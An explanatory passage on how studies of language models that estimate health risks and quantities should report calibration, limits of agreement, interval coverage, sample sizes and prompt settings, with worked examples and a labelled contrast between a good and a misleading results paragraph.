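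In its guidance on AI scribes, which turn medical conversations into notes, the MHRA considers a general warning such as "not for diagnosis" inadequate if safer design could reduce the risk, according to the law firm Bristows in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*. Another firm, Burges Salmon, adds that such a disclaimer does not stop a product from being a medical device if its maker also makes medical claims. The guidance does not cover consumer chatbots, but the argument about design applies to them too. Both chatbots declined to predict when Fowler would die, so their developers could presumably make them decline to grade his heart health.

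The argument that people have no better source is stronger for some estimates than for others. A model that estimates carbohydrates better than people with type 1 diabetes do could help them even if it doesn't meet the accuracy standard for glucose meters. For heart disease, better sources often exist. ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. Conventional calculators use such measurements to estimate risk, and researchers can check those estimates against later heart attacks.

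A wrong grade can also do the most harm to people without a doctor. Fowler sent his F to a doctor, who corrected it and ordered a further blood test that neither chatbot had suggested. Someone without a doctor might worry about an F for months, or might get a B on the first try and ignore a real problem.

Fowler found ChatGPT Health useful for plotting his watch data and answering narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. Those tasks involve reading and calculating, and users can check the answers against the records on their phones.

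## How calibration and intervals should be reported

Readers can check a model's estimates only if researchers publish the right results. Kuo and colleagues published no calibration analysis, so readers must calculate from their table of thresholds to see that ChatGPT greatly overestimated the risk of death. None of the three papers on digital twins reported the coverage of its forecasts. Five publications from 2024 and 2025 give guidance on what to report, but their guidance is much better for risks than for quantities such as grams of carbohydrate.

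### What the published guidance covers

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items that a study of a clinical prediction model should report, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts that list to language models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers questions for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 performance measures. The paper by Riley and colleagues covers uncertainty in individual risks.

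| Guidance | Written for | On calibration and intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues (TRIPOD+AI) | Researchers who develop or test a prediction model | Name all performance measures and plots used; give performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |
| Gallifant and colleagues (TRIPOD-LLM) | Researchers who develop or test a language model in health care | No item names calibration, confidence intervals or prediction intervals |
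| Moons and colleagues (PROBAST+AI) | Reviewers of prediction models | Ask whether the sample size was reasonable and whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, for example by calibration |
| Van Calster and colleagues | Researchers who test a model for a yes-or-no outcome | Always show a calibration plot, along with the AUC, a measure of clinical usefulness and the distribution of predicted risks |
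| Riley and colleagues | Researchers whose model estimates individual risks | Give an interval for each person's risk, or a calibration curve with a confidence band |

TRIPOD+AI requires researchers to list the performance measures they used but mentions calibration only as an example, so a paper that measured only the AUC could comply by listing it. PROBAST+AI partly closes this gap because a reviewer can answer "no" to the question about performance, but a single "no" does not automatically mean a high risk of bias.

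Collins and colleagues define prediction models broadly enough to include models that estimate a value instead of a risk. TRIPOD+AI therefore applies in principle to a model that forecasts a haemoglobin of 118 g/L, although they did not consider language models when they wrote it. But none of the five publications requires researchers to report limits of agreement for a generated quantity, or the coverage and width of the intervals around it.

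The January 2025 version of TRIPOD-LLM comes closest to covering run-to-run variation. It requires researchers to describe how they generated the text, including how consistent the outputs were. Its item on errors compared with a reference standard applies to tasks such as summarising and translation, but not to forecasting outcomes. A study of forecast blood counts could probably comply by naming correlation in advance as its only measure and reporting it.

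Riley and colleagues give the most attention to uncertainty in one person's predicted risk. In one of their examples, a model estimated a man's risk of prostate cancer at 5.1%, just above the 5% threshold at which he would choose a biopsy. Averaging over the uncertainty in the model gave 4.7%, just below the threshold. Users of a commercial chatbot can't make that calculation, so they have only the confidence band around a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues don't recommend always showing patients an interval, since it can confuse or worry them, but they want it to be available.

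### Reporting a probability

A paper that tests a model's risk estimates should include a calibration plot and give the intercept, slope and Brier score, each with a 95% confidence interval. It should also state how many patients had the event.

The calibration plot has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis. A smooth curve fitted to the individual outcomes follows the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated. A histogram underneath shows how many patients had each predicted risk, because the curve is unreliable where there are few patients. If a model gives only round percentages, the paper can also show the observed event rate at each one.

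The confidence band helps readers distinguish miscalibration from chance. In the breast cancer study that Riley and colleagues use as an example, the band for patients with an estimated risk of 20% runs from an actual risk of about 25% to 45%. The whole band is above 20%, so the model probably underestimated these patients' risk.

The intercept and slope summarise the curve in two numbers, making it easier to compare prompts, model versions and hospitals. They can't replace the plot, because a curve that is too high in the middle and too low at both ends can still have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. Van Calster and colleagues do not list the intercept, slope or Brier score as essential, but a small study should report them anyway because its curve will be hard to read. The study of delayed cerebral ischaemia is a good example. It reports an intercept and slope for each stage, both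 with intervals.

Beside the Brier score, the paper should give the score from assigning every patient the average risk, which in CURA's case was better.

The paper should also say whether the risks are percentages stated by the model or token probabilities, since their calibration can differ greatly. TRIPOD-LLM covers this with an item on how researchers determined the probabilities. If doctors are meant to act above a certain risk, the paper should report the net benefit at that threshold.

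Measuring calibration requires many patients. If 30 of 100 patients with an estimated risk near 30% have the event, the 95% confidence interval for their actual risk extends about 9 percentage points either way. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would require about 2,000 patients with similar estimates. A study of 200 patients is therefore too small to confirm that patients given a 30% estimate have a 30% risk.

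### Reporting a quantity

For a quantity, such as grams of carbohydrate or a haemoglobin value, the main results are the bias, the limits of agreement, and the coverage and width of any intervals. Researchers should report all of these for the whole group and for each subgroup they named in advance.

This is the formula for the *limits of agreement*, the range for about 95% of individual errors:

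limits of agreement = mean error ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the errors

Suppose a model estimates the carbohydrate in ten weighed meals, and these are the errors in grams (invented data):

−14, −8, −5, −1, 2, 4, 7, 9, 12, 24

1. The errors add up to 30, so the mean error, or bias, is 3 g.
2. The standard deviation is 10.9 g.
3. Multiplying 10.9 by 1.96 gives 21.3 g.
4. The limits are 3 − 21.3 and 3 + 21.3, or about −18 g and 24 g.

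At 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, a person using this model should expect most doses to be between 1.8 units too low and 2.4 units too high. Reporting only the bias, equivalent to 0.3 units, would make the model look nearly perfect.

The limits of agreement are estimates and need confidence intervals. The standard error of each limit is roughly 1.7 times the standard deviation of the errors, divided by the square root of the number of meals. With ten meals, each limit is uncertain by about 14 g either way. With 100 meals and the same spread of errors, the uncertainty is less than 4 g.

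The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and are about as large for small meals as for large ones. A plot of each error against the size of the meal shows whether the second assumption holds. If errors grow with the meal, as they did for patients' own counts and for most of the chatbots that Zagaroli and colleagues tested, the paper should give separate limits for small and large meals, or give the limits as percentages. If the errors do not follow a bell curve, the paper can instead report the range containing the middle 95% of them.

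The paper must also say how the researchers obtained the true values, since values from food tables are themselves estimates.

If the model also gives intervals, readers need their coverage, with a confidence interval, and their typical width. The interval score combines the two, but readers can't recover either from it. Papers should count true values above and below the intervals separately, because overestimating a meal and underestimating it cause different harms.

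The width of a model's intervals can be judged by comparing them with intervals of one fixed width. In the example above, an interval extending 21.3 g either side of each bias-corrected estimate would be about 43 g wide and have about 95% coverage. If the model's own 95% intervals had the same coverage but an average width of 50 g, users would do better with the fixed-width intervals.

Results for subgroups matter because good overall coverage can hide a failure, as it did in the study of hospital stays.

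### How many patients a coverage figure needs

Each measured value falls either inside its interval or outside, so coverage is a simple percentage. If the true coverage is p and the study has n independent patients, then

standard error of the observed coverage = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the observed coverage is 90% in 100 patients, its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The result is therefore compatible with a true coverage of 84%, which would mean that the intervals miss the true value for about one patient in six instead of one in ten.

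Rearranging the formula gives the number of patients needed for a chosen margin d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

A margin of 2 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.09/0.0004, or about 860 patients. Cutting the margin to a third requires nine times as many.

| Patients tested | Margin at 80% coverage | Margin at 90% coverage | Margin at 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points | 8.3 points | 6.0 points |
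| 100 | 7.8 points | 5.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 860 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |

The same sample sizes apply to each subgroup. If a fifth of patients are on chemotherapy, a study needs about 4,300 patients to measure coverage in that group to within 2 percentage points. It can't include patients whose outcomes the researchers used to set the width of the intervals, because coverage tends to be higher in those patients than in new ones.

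This formula fails when there are very few misses. If the intervals contain all 20 of 20 measured values, the formula gives a margin of zero, but an exact calculation gives a confidence interval of 83% to 100%.

### Why repeated answers do not add patients

A researcher with 100 patients could ask a model about each one ten times and collect 1,000 answers. Putting 1,000 into the formula would shrink the margin from 6 points to less than 2, but the smaller margin would be wrong because the formula assumes independent results. If the model's interval misses a patient's haemoglobin because the patient has an undiagnosed bleed, its other nine intervals for that patient will probably miss too.

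With n patients, m answers each, and a correlation r between the results for the same patient, the answers are worth

effective number of patients = n × m/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.8, the 1,000 answers give only as much information as single answers for 122 patients, and the margin is still more than 5 points. Even unlimited repeats could not raise this effective number above 125 (100/0.8). Repeated answers are often highly correlated. In the study by Ay and colleagues, repeated risk estimates had an intraclass correlation of 0.968, on a scale where 1 means all the variation is between patients.

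Testing several versions of a model on the same patients causes a similar problem. Bigan and Dufour tested the predictions from each of nine training sets on 400 patients, which gave 3,600 predictions per method. Because the test sets overlapped, these predictions covered at most 450 different patients, so the researchers did not pool them to calculate confidence intervals.

Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary from run to run, and a paper should report this variation separately from the error. For the error and the coverage, researchers can analyse one result per patient, or calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole patients with all their answers.

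### Reporting how the researchers used the language model

A conventional risk calculator gives the same answer to anyone who enters the same data, but a language model's answer also depends on details that a paper can easily leave out:

| Item | What the paper should give |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, or the displayed name if the provider reveals no version, and the dates of all requests |
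| Prompt | The complete text, including general instructions and any example patients |
| Settings | Temperature, level of reasoning, memory, web search, and whether each request contained one patient or several |
| Repeats | The number of answers per patient and how much they varied |
| Combination | Whether the final estimate is the first answer, the mean or the median, and how the researchers combined the ends of the intervals |
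| Failed outputs | How many requests gave no usable number, for which patients, and what the researchers did about them |
| Updates | Whether the model changed during the study, and the results of any retest |

TRIPOD-LLM covers the model, the date, the prompt and the main settings, but it has no separate items for the number of repeats, how researchers combined them, or failed outputs.

Bigan and Dufour identify their commercial model as the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024, which they used in January 2026 at a temperature of zero. Another team can repeat their work for as long as OpenAI offers that version. Ay and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, as a doctor might, so they could report only the displayed name, "GPT-5.5 Thinking", and could not set the temperature. They gave the dates, 16 to 18 May 2026, and kept the prompt fixed after a trial of nine requests. Their paper is about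 as complete as a study of a public chatbot can be, but another team could not be sure of testing the same model.

Many papers don't fully describe their prompts or the model they used. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies, none of which printed its prompts in full and only two of which gave the model's settings. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* covered 23 studies and found that they often omitted details of the model and the prompts. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found the reporting in radiology studies insufficient.

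The way a paper counts failed outputs can change its results considerably. Suppose a model gives usable 90% intervals for 90 of 100 patients and declines to answer for the ten sickest. If 81 of the intervals contain the measured value, coverage is 90% among usable answers but 81% among all patients. A paper should report both figures. Ay and colleagues set their rules for failed outputs before collecting data. They would ask once for a missing item, try once more in a new chat after a refusal, and then record the case as "not evaluable".

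The reported results should also match how people will use the model. Suppose the errors in a model's average answers have a standard deviation of 12 g across meals, and single answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 g. The errors then have a standard deviation of 13 g for single answers and 12.1 g for the mean of ten. If users will ask only once, the paper should give the limits of agreement for single answers, even though they are wider.

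After a model update, researchers should retest the new version on the same patients and compare the results patient by patient. Suppose the old version's intervals contained the measured value for 270 of 300 patients and the new version's for 255. Coverage has fallen by 5 points, from 90% to 85%. If the researchers treat the two results as coming from separate groups, the margin of error is 5.3 points and the fall could be due to chance. But suppose the new intervals missed the measured value for 20 patients whose old intervals had contained it, and the reverse was true for five. A paired comparison then has a margin of error of only 3.2 points, so the fall is probably real.

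### The burden on small studies

Researchers at a small hospital could object that these requirements would make their work impossible. Few could weigh 860 meals, and a specialist in a rare disease may see 40 suitable patients in a decade. Repeated requests to a commercial model cost money, and the analysis may require a statistician. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that testing language models takes specialised expertise and resources, and call for investment beyond large academic centres. If journals accepted only studies that met every requirement, doctors might have no published evidence about rare diseases.

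The objection is sound for sample size but weak for most other items. Recording the version, dates, prompt and failures takes little time if researchers do it as they go. Collins and colleagues let them put details in a supplement or refer to a public protocol. Anyone who has calculated an AUC already has the predicted risks and outcomes needed to calculate a calibration intercept and slope and a Brier score.

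A small study can be worth publishing even if its margin of error is wider than 2 points. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias from imprecision, which is the wide confidence interval that comes from a small sample. If a model's 90% intervals contain the measured value for 36 of 40 patients, the paper can report coverage of 90% with a confidence interval of about 77% to 96%, so that readers can see how little the study has established. Twenty-two studies of that size would together include 880 patients, enough for a margin of 2 points if they all used the same model and prompt.

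Small studies would be easiest to combine if researchers published four numbers for each patient: the estimate, the two ends of the interval and the measured value. Other teams could then calculate any measure the paper left out. Some ethics committees may not allow this, but the published data needn't include names, dates or diagnoses.

Coverage is harder to estimate in subgroups. If the 40 patients fall into four groups of ten, and the intervals contain the true value for nine of the ten patients in one group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's coverage is about 60% to 98%. The researchers should report the counts for each group without drawing conclusions about any group.

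A team with a limited budget should add patients before it adds repeat requests. Two hundred requests could cover 200 patients once or 40 patients five times, and covering 200 patients gives much better estimates of error and coverage. To measure run-to-run variation, the team can repeat the requests for a small sample, as Ay and colleagues did with 20 patients.

### The same results reported well and badly

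Suppose researchers test a language model that forecasts haemoglobin four weeks ahead. The methods section gives the version, prompt and settings, and this is the results paragraph:

> This example of a full report uses invented data. The study included 300 patients, 60 of them on chemotherapy, with one measured value each. The forecast and each end of the 90% interval were medians of three answers. The model gave no usable answer for six patients, four of them on chemotherapy. For the other 294, forecasts were 2.0 g/L too high on average (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3), with limits of agreement from −20 to 24 g/L. The average size of the error was 8.5 g/L, compared with 9.0 g/L for repeating the last measured value (difference 0.5, confidence interval −0.2 to 1.2). The intervals, which we had widened using 200 other patients, had a median width of 33 g/L. They contained the measured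 value for 264 of all 300 patients (88%, confidence interval 84% to 91%). Of the remaining 36 patients, 21 had values below the interval, nine had values above it and six had no forecast. Coverage was 92.5% (88% to 95%) for the 240 patients not on chemotherapy and 70% (57% to 80%) for the 60 who were. Repeated answers for the same patient had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 g/L.

Another team could describe the same study like this:

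> **This report of the same invented data is misleading.** The model predicted haemoglobin accurately across 882 forecasts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with measured values and an average error of only 2.0 g/L (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.7). Its calibrated 90% intervals contained 90% of measured values. Repeated answers varied by only 1.5 g/L, which confirms that the model is reliable.

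The second paragraph counts each of the 294 patients three times, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. Its "average error" is the bias, which can be small even though errors typically exceed 8 g/L. The correlation is high mainly because haemoglobin varies widely between patients, and repeating each patient's last value might do nearly as well. The 90% coverage excludes the six patients without a forecast. The small variation between answers is not evidence of accuracy.

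The most harmful omission is the result for chemotherapy. A cancer specialist who read only the second paragraph would expect the intervals to fail for one patient in ten, but for patients on chemotherapy they failed or were missing for three in ten.
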